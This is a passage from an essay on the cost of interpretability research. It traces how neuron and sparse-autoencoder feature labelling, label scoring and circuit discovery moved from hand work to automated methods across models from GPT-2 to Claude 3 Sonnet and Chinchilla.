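In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) explains that he closed the game because it served only one part of one research question and he wanted the site to be useful to more researchers. He does not mention the price of labels. Players had also found some polysemantic neurons impossible to sum up, and researchers' interest had moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features. The first collection of features that the relaunched site made searchable had about 300,000 for GPT-2 small alone, thirty times the number of labels that players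 had written. GPT-3.5 Turbo, rather than players, labelled these features.

By March 2025 the site held more than 50 million labels for units in 11 models, about 5,000 times what the game had collected. OpenAI's method remained in use after the game ended. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page describes a version that Lin adapted to newer models, and in 2026, long after labels had stopped being scarce, the site still shows a GPT-2 small feature that GPT-4o mini labelled as "references to the character Spider-Man".

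### A labeller trained to be cheap

The research organisation Transluce explicitly aimed to make neuron labels good and cheap enough for frontier models. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that the human labour needed to understand a model's internal activity makes research costly to scale and often restricts it to narrow sets of behaviours. They began with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model about five times the size of GPT-2 XL. It has only one and a half times as many neurons (458,752) because its layers have a different design.

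Their main idea was to write many labels for each neuron and keep the best. Doing this with OpenAI's method would have been expensive, because each candidate needs a score, and scoring requires a large model and a long prompt. Choi and colleagues instead trained a small model for the job:

1. They had GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, write many candidate labels per neuron from its strongest examples.
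2. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to predict activations from a label. Training made a long prompt with worked examples unnecessary.
3. They used this simulator to pick the best of 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons, and trained GPT-4o mini to write labels like those.
4. The trained labeller then wrote 25 candidates for every neuron in the model, and the simulator picked the best.

They did this twice for each neuron, because Llama's neurons can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations. The labelling used 50.8 billion tokens of input and cost $15,951. Scoring cost another $5,174, bringing the total to 4.6 cents per neuron. At the price Lee and colleagues had paid for GPT-4 a year earlier, the input alone would have cost about $1.5 million.

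For comparison, one of the paper's authors labelled 100 neurons by hand in six hours, or 3.6 minutes each, and tried an average of three labels per neuron, revising them after seeing the simulator's score. At 15 dollars an hour, which is low pay for an expert, labelling the whole model this way would cost about 413,000 dollars. Covering both positive and negative activations would double the cost.

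The machine's labels scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. The simulator had been trained on machine-written labels and might have given them higher scores for that reason, so the team also used a larger Llama model without special training. The machine's labels still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34. A year and a half earlier, GPT-4's labels had scored below those of contractors.

Average scores were also well above the 0.15 that Choi and colleagues quote for OpenAI's labels, even though the subject model was larger. The scores are not directly comparable, because the subject models, texts and simulators all differ. Still, OpenAI's poor results on larger models did not mean that a different method would also fail on them.

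Choi and colleagues scored the new labels on 20 strongly activating passages and 5 random ones, so labels that are too broad could still score well, which is the weakness Huang and colleagues found in the old labels. Picking the best of 25 candidates by score may also have introduced a new weakness, because it favours any label that exploits a quirk of the simulator. The team acknowledges that the simulator may have learned patterns that mean nothing to people, and says that tests with users showed a need for more precise labels. A full evaluation on fresh text would have taken 116 hours of processor time, so they did most of their comparisons on the passages they had used to select the labels, after checking on 100 neurons that this made little difference.

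### Why GPT-2 and not a larger model

OpenAI could have studied GPT-3, to which it had full access. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and about 4.7 million neurons, fifteen times as many neurons as GPT-2 XL. At the 31 cents per neuron that an outsider would have paid in mid-2023, labelling and scoring them all would have cost roughly 1.5 million dollars. OpenAI described its procedure as "quite compute intensive", so cost may have been a consideration, but it does not give cost as its reason for choosing GPT-2. The poor scores on larger models were probably a better reason, since OpenAI would have spent fifteen times as much to get worse labels.

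GPT-2 also suited OpenAI because other researchers could download its parameters. They needed these to improve on the labelling method, which was OpenAI's aim in releasing the labels and a tool for viewing them. The published data then gave Lee and colleagues and Neuronpedia a further reason to stay with GPT-2. Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's labels and scores to choose their neurons and judge their own labels, and Lin built the first version of Neuronpedia on them.

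In these projects, cost most clearly affected how much of a model people labelled and how well they tested the labels. Lee and colleagues covered about 1 percent of GPT-2 XL because of their budget, and Lin set limits on his players.

The move to Llama 3.1 8B, seventeen months after OpenAI's labels, is some evidence that cost had also limited the size of the models studied. Choi and colleagues designed their method around cost and used it on a larger model. Size still affected what they could label at a given price. The same procedure would have cost about 105,000 dollars instead of 21,000 on Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone could also download and which has about 2.3 million neurons. But better open-weight models had also appeared in the meantime. Llama 3.1 did not exist when Bills and colleagues published their labels, so a cheaper labeller in 2023 could not have led anyone to study it.

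## Sparse autoencoder features, from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons were poor partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a problem that cheaper labeling could not fix. Five months after OpenAI published those labels, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which they used sparse autoencoders to split the activity of 512 neurons into thousands of features that were much easier to describe. The method also left researchers with far more features to label than there had been neurons.

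### How an autoencoder splits up neurons

One of the 512 neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues suspect that such mixtures come from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work because most features are rare. Korean text and web requests, for example, seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with each other.

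A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It approximates the list of neuron activations *x* as a sum:

*x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) × d_i*

Here *b* is a constant, *d_i* is the combination of neurons that belongs to feature *i*, and *f_i(x)* is how active the feature is, which is never below zero. Training looks for the values that make the following quantity as small as possible, where *x̂* is the approximation:

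*|x − x̂|² + λ × Σ f_i(x)*

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each *x* with few active features. Suppose there are two neurons with activations 3 and 4, and three features whose combinations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first two features to 3 and 4 reproduces the activations exactly, with a total activity of 7. Setting just the third feature to 5 also reproduces them exactly, with a total activity of 5, so training favours the description with one active feature.

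Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. The smallest had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. There may be no correct number of features to label. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small set could summarize a large model.

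### One rater and 162 units

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, which they called the "simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". By the formula given earlier, it has about 200,000 parameters, not counting the word tables. They expected such a small model to have fewer features, so a smaller autoencoder might capture most of them. Small autoencoders take little compute to train, which let the team try many settings. The transformer also needed little compute, so they could train it for a very long time, which they thought might give cleaner features. In a one-layer model, a feature affects the output almost directly, so they could easily check its effects. They do not list the price of labels among their reasons for choosing this model.

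Labelling did affect how Bricken and colleagues tested the features. For their most detailed tests, they picked features that a program could check, such as one for Arabic script, which has its own characters. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which this feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. They say they chose features that were easy to analyse, and that a program could not as easily recognise text about fantasy games, for example.

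The team relied on human judgment to assess typical features because it had no automatic measure it trusted more. One author rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid judging units only by their strongest examples, the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 intervals and drew examples from all of them. The rater scored each interval separately for how well its examples fit the proposed description.

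The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where a 0 meant that the rater could not guess what the neuron represented. Bricken and colleagues considered a unit scoring above 8 quite interpretable. They describe the method as "labor intensive", which kept the sample to 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. Even if all 162 had been features, they would make up only 4 percent of the 4,096 in the autoencoder that the team studied most. Only one person rated the sample, so the study could not measure how far other people would agree with the scores.

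For a larger sample, the team had Anthropic's model Claude write labels and predict activations from them, much as GPT-4 had done for GPT-2. Claude also predicted which words each feature or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

The team wanted to measure how much of the network the labels explained, but the test was too expensive even with a model doing the work. It would have required replacing every feature's real activation with a prediction from its label. For 100,000 features and a single text of 4,096 tokens, they estimated this would cost $12,500 to $25,000, and a proper test would need many texts.

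### Thirty-four million features

Eight months later, in May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling to customers. In a blog post, the programmer Willison (2024) describes Sonnet as the mid-point between the inexpensive Haiku and the more capable Opus, so it was not Anthropic's largest model. The features he quotes, from two autoencoders with roughly 1 million and 34 million features, include one for sycophantic praise and one for sarcastic praise.

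At the earlier rate of two minutes and 50 cents per unit, labeling 34 million features by hand would take 1.1 million hours and cost 17 million dollars in wages. A sample of 162 units, as in the one-layer study, would cover about 0.0005 percent of the features. Templeton and colleagues instead had a model write labels and predict activations from them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach to OpenAI's.

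The need to limit computation probably affected which part of Sonnet the team studied. According to yixionghao's reading notes on the paper, *Mono Semanticity in Claude 3 Sonnet*, the autoencoders used the vector that passes from layer to layer halfway through the model, partly because it is shorter than the list of neuron activations and so takes less computation to work with. According to the notes, larger autoencoders also had a higher share of features that were never active in ten million tokens, which nobody would need to label.

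### How people rated features and neurons

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) asked people to rate features from Pythia-70M, a much smaller model with 70 million parameters. The raters saw text that activated a unit and the words the unit made more or less likely, then wrote a description and rated the unit's interpretability from 0 to 100. Some units were chosen at random. Others were the 30 that most affected the model on a particular task, either choosing the right verb form or telling professors from nurses by their biographies.

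| Units | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most important for verb forms | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most important for professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Raters gave random features only moderate scores, and gave higher scores to features that mattered for a task. Neurons scored about the same whether or not they mattered. Marks and colleagues call the raters crowdworkers, but recruited them from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. Ordinary crowd workers might give different ratings. Even these raters tended to describe a text's topic and overlook grammar, writing, for instance, "text about politics" for a feature that responded to plural nouns.

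The study also suggests a way to avoid labelling most features. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On balanced data, it identified the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time and the profession only 61.9 percent. A program then found the 67 features that most affected the classifier's answers. The researchers inspected each one and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on professions rose to 88.5 percent, and to 93.1 percent after some retraining. They gave up on doing the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

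The autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a very small model, have more than 600,000 features. Labelling them all at 50 cents each would cost over $300,000, compared with about $34 for the 67 that mattered. But the need to annotate by hand still limited how much of the model's computation the researchers could explain. They limited a circuit for verb forms to 86 parts so that they could annotate them all, and that circuit accounted for only 21 percent of the model's performance on the task.

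### Detection and fuzzing

In July 2024 EleutherAI released free software for labelling features and testing the labels. The version that Paulo and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. A program runs the subject model and its autoencoder on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active.
2. Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate the feature, with the activating words marked, and writes a label.
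3. A model reads the label and some new passages, and answers simple questions about them. The share of right answers is the label's score.

OpenAI's simulation test requires predicting a feature's activation at every token, which is demanding because a feature is typically active in fewer than one passage in 10,000. Paulo and colleagues argued that a label mainly needs to separate the passages that activate the feature from those that don't, and they designed cheaper tests for this.

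In detection, the model predicts which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, a program marks either the activating words or other words in each passage, and the model predicts which passages have the right words marked. Suppose a feature responds to a verb of motion, but only in stories about horses. The label "stories about horses" could do well on detection but should fail at fuzzing, because it doesn't identify the word. The label "verbs of motion" could do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

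As in OpenAI's test, passages chosen at random rarely reveal that a label is too broad. For example, EleutherAI describes a feature labelled "the word 'stop'" that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". When EleutherAI had a model write new sentences from the labels, the sentences for a significant fraction of the labels did not activate the corresponding feature.

Paulo and colleagues also checked their tests against people, who rated how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages. Fuzzing scores correlated best with these ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Labels by Llama and by the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as labels by a person. That comparison is limited, since in EleutherAI's original experiment one researcher labelled 35 features while each model labelled 350.

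Some features need labels that describe their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, though the text that activates it has no simple pattern. They tested labels for such features by turning the feature up and measuring whether the label matched what the model then wrote. Features that scored badly on fuzzing tended to do slightly better on this test. A low fuzzing score can therefore mean that the researchers looked for a pattern in the text that activates the feature when they should have looked at its effect on the output.

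### When checking costs more than writing

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost 1,300 dollars with Llama 3.1 and 8,500 dollars with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025, Paulo and colleagues gave a price of 200 dollars per million labels, which covers only writing them. The next table converts both groups' figures to dollars per million features. The cheaper model is GPT-4o mini in the 2024 rows and Llama 70B in the 2025 rows.

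| Task | Year | Cheaper model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing one label | 2024 | 160 | 3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing, 5 examples | 2024 | 125 | 2,540 |
| Simulation, 5 examples | 2024 | 4,700 | 96,000 |
| Detection, 100 examples | 2025 | 5,880 | 55,000 |
| Fuzzing, 100 examples | 2025 | 6,760 | 62,000 |
| Simulation, 100 examples | 2025 | 36,000 | 315,000 |

Using Claude to write a label and run one test of it on five examples would cost $5,940 per million features, or about $8,900 for 1.5 million. That is close to EleutherAI's total of $8,500, which therefore probably covered only a light test of each label. Testing on 100 examples costs about twenty times as much as testing on five, which makes testing a label far more expensive than writing it.

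The figure of 200 dollars for writing labels may be too low. At the price per token implied by the Llama scoring costs, reading forty 32-token passages (1,280 tokens) for each feature would cost about 440 dollars per million features. Even at that price, detection on 100 examples would cost about 13 times as much as writing the label. The simulation prices for 2025 also assume that the researcher can see the model's probabilities for the tokens in the prompt. Without them, each token needs a separate prediction, and the price with Claude rises to 2.2 million dollars.

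For *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) spent about 50 dollars labelling 540 features with GPT-4.1. Writing the labels cost 5 dollars, and testing them by detection and fuzzing, with 100 examples for each, cost 45.

The team kept costs low by choosing features before labelling them. The subject model, Llama 3.2 1B, had about 2.1 million features across its 16 layers. The team wanted those that belonged to a single language, so a program selected features active in at least 98 percent of the examples in one language and less than half as often in any other. Labelling and testing all 2.1 million at the same price would have cost about 194,000 dollars.

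### The cost of training autoencoders

Researchers must train an autoencoder before they can label its features, and training takes more computation for a larger model. An autoencoder with *F* features for a vector of *d* numbers has about 2 × *d* × *F* parameters, half for encoding the vector and half for reconstructing it. Andrylie and colleagues used autoencoders that others had trained. Those for Llama came from EleutherAI, and those for two models in Google's Gemma 2 family came from Gemma Scope, a free collection from Google DeepMind. The table gives approximate sizes for the sets they used, with one autoencoder per layer.

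| Subject model | Parameters in the model | Features | Parameters in the autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 2.1 million | 8.6 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 1.7 million | 7.9 billion |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 billion | 5.5 million | 39 billion |

In each case the autoencoders are several times larger than the model they describe. They need much less training text than the model does, which keeps the cost down. If training takes six operations per parameter for each token, as assumed earlier, then over *T* tokens

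*operations per feature = 6 × 2 × d × T = 12 × d × T*

The Llama vectors have 2,048 numbers. Training on 10 billion tokens of text costs about 900 dollars per million features, assuming a processor that costs 2 dollars an hour and performs 150 trillion useful operations a second. For a model with vectors four times as long, training costs about 3,600 dollars per million features. The price of a label stays the same as long as the labelling model reads the same amount of text.

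By this estimate, testing every label on 100 examples would cost more than training the autoencoders. But researchers can label only some of the features, such as 540 out of 2.1 million, or inspect 67 out of 600,000, while they have to train the whole autoencoder before they can choose which ones to study. This may be why Marks and colleagues named training as the main obstacle to using their method on larger models and did not mention labels. The estimate also covers only one successful training run, whereas Bricken and colleagues published features from 90 autoencoders for their one-layer experiments alone.

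Training sparse autoencoders may need less data than researchers have used. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5 million to 500 million tokens for three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reproduced the models' activity nearly as well as those trained on 500 million. More data did not consistently improve scores for automatic labels either. The team kept the number of training steps fixed, so the experiment did not measure how much computing a smaller data set would save.

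The features themselves did change. In one set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of the features from the 5-million-token version closely matched a feature from the 500-million-token version, compared with 29 percent from the 50-million-token version. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. Bricken and colleagues, however, found a close match for their Arabic feature in a second transformer, though features with such an obvious meaning may be unusually stable. If a new autoencoder has different features, researchers have to pay for new labels, so labels are harder to reuse than the annotated sentences and pictures of earlier studies.

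### What a cheap score is worth

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether automatic scores stay the same when researchers make different but equally reasonable choices. They took about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, and changed one thing at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the label, or the label's wording. The same model, Gemini Flash, did all the scoring.

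They measured reliability by comparing how much scores differ between features with how much one feature's score changes from run to run:

*reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)*

If the variance between features is 1 and the variance within a feature is 3, the reliability is 0.25. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the scores are mostly noise. In each cell below, the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

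| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable test overall, but its scores still changed a great deal when the program drew different examples from the same text. The ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as chance would predict, which is fewer than one shared feature on average in a set of 250, so using such a ranking to decide which features to study is almost the same as choosing at random.

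Averages were much more stable. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four very different collections of text. A group can probably trust the average as a measure of how well its labels work as a whole, provided it compares only scores that it produced in the same way. Researchers often use these scores to compare autoencoder designs from different papers, but van der Ben and colleagues found that the choices they varied affected the scores more than the design did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the design for less than 7 percent.

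Some of the instability may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia than on a collection of programs. But scores also changed between two general collections of web text, where this explanation is much weaker. Reliability can also be low because the features in the sample are about equally easy to describe, which makes the variance between them small.

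The results for fuzzing are hard to reconcile with those of Paulo and colleagues, who found that it agreed best with people. A score with reliability *r* should not correlate with any other measure at more than about √*r*. A correlation of 0.69 therefore requires a reliability of at least 0.48, but van der Ben and colleagues never found more than 0.35 for fuzzing. The two teams used different subject models, scoring models and samples, and their versions of the test may behave differently. The 2026 study covers one layer of each model and one scoring model, so it does not show that fuzzing fails everywhere.

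Repeating a test makes its average more reliable but costs more. If the errors are independent, averaging *k* runs gives a reliability of

*k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Raising detection from 0.18 to 0.75 on Pythia would take 14 runs with fresh examples, and raising it from 0.07 to the same level on Apertus would take about 40. Longer tests with more examples might have the same effect. Either way, a dependable score for an individual feature costs many times the advertised price, which cancels much of the savings from automatic labels.

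### Which models had features to label

Anthropic moved from a one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet before EleutherAI's cheaper tests appeared, so those tests cannot have caused the move. Bricken and colleagues were already using Claude to write labels in 2023, and they said they started with a small model because it took little compute to train and was simple enough to analyse. Automatic labels probably made it more worthwhile to train an autoencoder with 34 million features, but they were not strictly necessary, because a program can also find features by running the model on chosen text, as Andrylie and colleagues did for languages.

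Some outside researchers moved on to large open models after labels became cheap. In 2025, Goodfire released autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Others stayed with small models. Andrylie and colleagues studied models with 1 to 9 billion parameters in 2025, and the two studies from 2026 used models with at most 8 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained autoencoders on their own models, Claude and GPT-4, in 2024. Outside researchers could not do the same, whatever their budget, because those models' internal activity was not public.

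Free autoencoders made some open models much easier to study than others. Andrylie and colleagues chose Llama 3.2 1B for the languages it supports, and they could start immediately because EleutherAI had already trained autoencoders for all its layers. Van der Ben and colleagues downloaded autoencoders for Pythia-160M but had to train the first ones for Apertus. A university group could evidently afford to do this for one layer of a model with 8 billion parameters. In 2025, Google DeepMind followed Gemma Scope with a second collection of autoencoders, for its Gemma 3 models. EleutherAI published its labels for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B through Neuronpedia, so researchers who study either model can start with existing features and labels.

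## Circuits traced by hand, from InceptionV1 to Claude

To understand a circuit, researchers have to trace which parts of the network affect which others, guess what each part contributes, and design experiments to test those guesses. This mainly takes researchers' time, because it requires someone who can read a network's parameters and notice when a result makes no sense. A crowd worker can judge whether a picture fits a label without those skills.

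### InceptionV1, neuron by neuron

In 2020 a group at OpenAI began the Circuits project, an attempt to understand one network by studying its neurons and the connections between them. They chose InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet, which crowd workers later compared with newer models. The group counted around 10,000 neurons in it, which the organisers thought a group of people could work through.

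To study a neuron, the researchers looked at photographs that activated it, images synthesised to activate it strongly, and its connections to the layers before and after. They sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families, such as neurons that detect the same shape at different angles. They wrote whole articles about some neurons and spent only a few minutes on others. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), the essay that introduced the project, mentions thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. If the total was 3,000 hours, that would average 18 minutes for each neuron in InceptionV1.

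Researchers put far more work into the curve detectors, ten neurons in one early layer that each respond to curves at a different angle. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on one of them, 3b:379. Many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each activated the neuron. He used four groups: curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, curves at a very different angle, and images with no curve.

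The groups matched different levels of activation, but the neuron also responded to many images in which he had seen no suitable curve. Many of those images turned out to contain faint curves. After hundreds of images, he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. When the team weighted images by how strongly they activated the neuron, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of its activity.

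At six seconds an image, sorting 800 images takes 80 minutes, and a crowd worker could have done it for about 20 dollars. The rest of the work was much harder to give to crowd workers. The team drew artificial curves of varying angle and tightness, and rotated photographs to see whether one neuron's activity rose as another's fell. They also read the parameters that connect 3b:379 to the layer before it, and found that detectors for curves at similar angles excite it and detectors for opposing angles inhibit it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team built artificial curve detectors by setting every parameter by hand, and these responded to drawn curves much as the originals did.

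Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. If one person worked on them for three months, or about 500 hours, that would be 50 hours per neuron. At that rate, studying all 10,000 neurons would take 250 years of full-time work.

Cammarata and colleagues reply that they had understood the basics at first glance, and that this is usually possible. That may be true of curve detectors, but other neurons are harder to understand. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, a researcher has to consider 25 connections instead of one. Even the known family of curve detectors was incomplete. Researchers who later applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 found more that nobody could see by looking at single neurons.

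### Why the work stayed with one network

Two years before the project began, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful". GoogLeNet later ranked first of 835 models on the automatic score for vision models, which supported this impression. The article also warned that a person would need hours to understand all the channels that slightly affect a network's decision about one image. It used a program to combine neurons into a few groups that a person could understand, but every image needed new groups.

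Labour also limited comparisons with other networks. Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG and a ResNet as well, but they called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks.

Software added to the work of moving to another model. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), the image-synthesis program generally yields just one extreme example of what a neuron responds to, whereas photographs show the whole range. Researchers therefore added a second goal that rewards the program for making several images that differ from one another.

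The two main settings are the number of times the program adjusts an image and the weight of this second goal. The values tuned for GoogLeNet did not carry over to other networks. Zimmermann and colleagues found that this was because the best values depended on the model and the layer, and sometimes differed between units in the same layer. Their procedure makes at least 2,500 adjustments and stops when progress slows. It then searches for the largest weight that still produces images that activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph.

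Each attempt took 2 to 90 minutes on one graphics processor, and the search needs at least eight attempts per unit. At eight attempts per unit, a sample of 84 units would take about 22 to 1,000 processor hours. For vision transformers, the team considered a published method but found that one of its steps added so much noise that the program was in effect trying images at random. Without the noise, the images were unintelligible.

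Researchers who stayed with InceptionV1 avoided all this. They had settings that worked, and could download ready-made images for its channels.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the best-known language-model circuit, which is in GPT-2 small. Most of the team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied a task they called indirect object identification. The prompt mentions Mary and John going to a shop and ends with "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The team chose this task partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

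GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head is a part of the attention mechanism that takes information from some earlier words and adds it to the vector at the current position. To find the heads that mattered, the researchers used a method they named path patching:

1. They ran the model on a sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and saved every head's output.
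2. They ran the original sentence again, but replaced one head's output with the saved output from the copy. The replacement affected only the direct routes from that head to a chosen target, which at first was the model's final output.
3. They measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell.
4. They studied the heads with the largest effects, looking at which words they attended to and testing what they did with them. These heads then became the new target.

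A program can carry out the first three steps, but the fourth requires ideas about what a head might be doing. Working backwards, the team found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads use this information to turn the attention of the name mover heads, which copy "Mary" to the output, away from "John".

The circuit also includes two negative name mover heads, which make the right answer less likely, perhaps because this limits the penalty for confident mistakes. When the researchers switched off all three name mover heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. They found eight of these backup heads.

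### How complete the explanation was

A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured performance by *F*, the average difference between the logits of the two names. For the whole model *M* it was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. They tested the circuit *C* by replacing every head outside it with its average output, and compared the results:

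*difference in performance = |F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46*

The circuit reached 87 percent of the model's performance. This test is fairly easy to pass. A simpler circuit did about as well, although it left out the backup and negative heads, which the model uses.

A harder test removes the same set of heads *K* from both the circuit and the model:

*incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|*

If the circuit contained everything that mattered, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model would degrade both equally. But the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, far too many to test. Removing random subsets produced small differences between the two, but when the team searched for the worst cases, it found subsets with a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the whole effect it was trying to explain.

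The explanation did lead to a useful prediction. Since the circuit works by detecting repeated names, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. When the researchers inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

Wang and colleagues say they left out some checks on the duplicate token heads and one other class of heads for lack of time. They also did a preliminary study of GPT-2 medium, the next larger version. A few heads again affected the output directly, but some of these did not attend to either name, so the larger model probably does something more complicated. The team described scaling up as a future challenge and defended detailed work on one model by comparing it to the study of model organisms in biology.

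### A program that looks for circuits

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) wrote that reliance on manual inspection was a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviours. They divided the search for a circuit into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, sentences that produce it and a way to measure it. They then decide how finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads or single neurons. Finally, they remove as many connections as possible without losing the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with a program called ACDC.

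ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. For each connection, it replaces the signal with one from a sentence that does not call for the behaviour, and measures how far the model's predictions move. If *G* is the full model, *H* the current circuit and *H′* the circuit without the connection, the program deletes the connection when

*D(G, H′) − D(G, H) < τ*

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the researcher chooses the threshold *τ*. Suppose *τ* is 0.01 and the current divergence is 0.050. The program deletes a connection if removing it raises the divergence to 0.052, but keeps it if removing it raises the divergence to 0.090.

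One test of ACDC used sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

The program was less successful at finding the whole circuit for names. It missed the negative name mover heads except at very small thresholds, because these heads make the model's answers worse and the program searches for parts that help. Its results also varied greatly with the measure and the replacement sentences. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits for both tasks without human intervention, which is more than Conmy and colleagues claim.

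People had to choose the task before ACDC ran and work out afterwards what each remaining part did. The team also judged ACDC largely against circuits that researchers had traced by hand, which probably contained mistakes. Two tests avoided this problem. One used two tiny transformers that the team generated from known algorithms. The other measured only how closely a circuit's predictions matched the full model's and how few connections it needed.

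ACDC also replaced labour with computing that grows steeply with model size. The number of possible connections rises roughly with the square of the number of heads. Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, has 5,120 heads, about 36 times as many as GPT-2 small, so it would have about 1,300 times as many connections. Each test would also need about 600 times as much computing, so a full search would need roughly 750,000 times as much. However, faster methods can estimate the effects of all components at once.

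### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) appeared three months after ACDC but did not use it. The paper tested whether methods developed on small models would work on Chinchilla, which was hundreds of times larger. The task also required a large model. On multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68 percent of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 percent, about the same as guessing.

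The researchers studied how the model finds the letter that goes with the right answer, leaving aside how it knows that answer. Because a transformer adds up the outputs of its parts, they could calculate each part's direct contribution to the final logits from a single run per question. Averaged over 128 questions, 32 attention heads and 13 blocks of neurons supplied 80 percent of the positive contributions. Transplanting the activity of these 45 parts from one question to another was enough to make the model give the second question's answer almost as well as usual.

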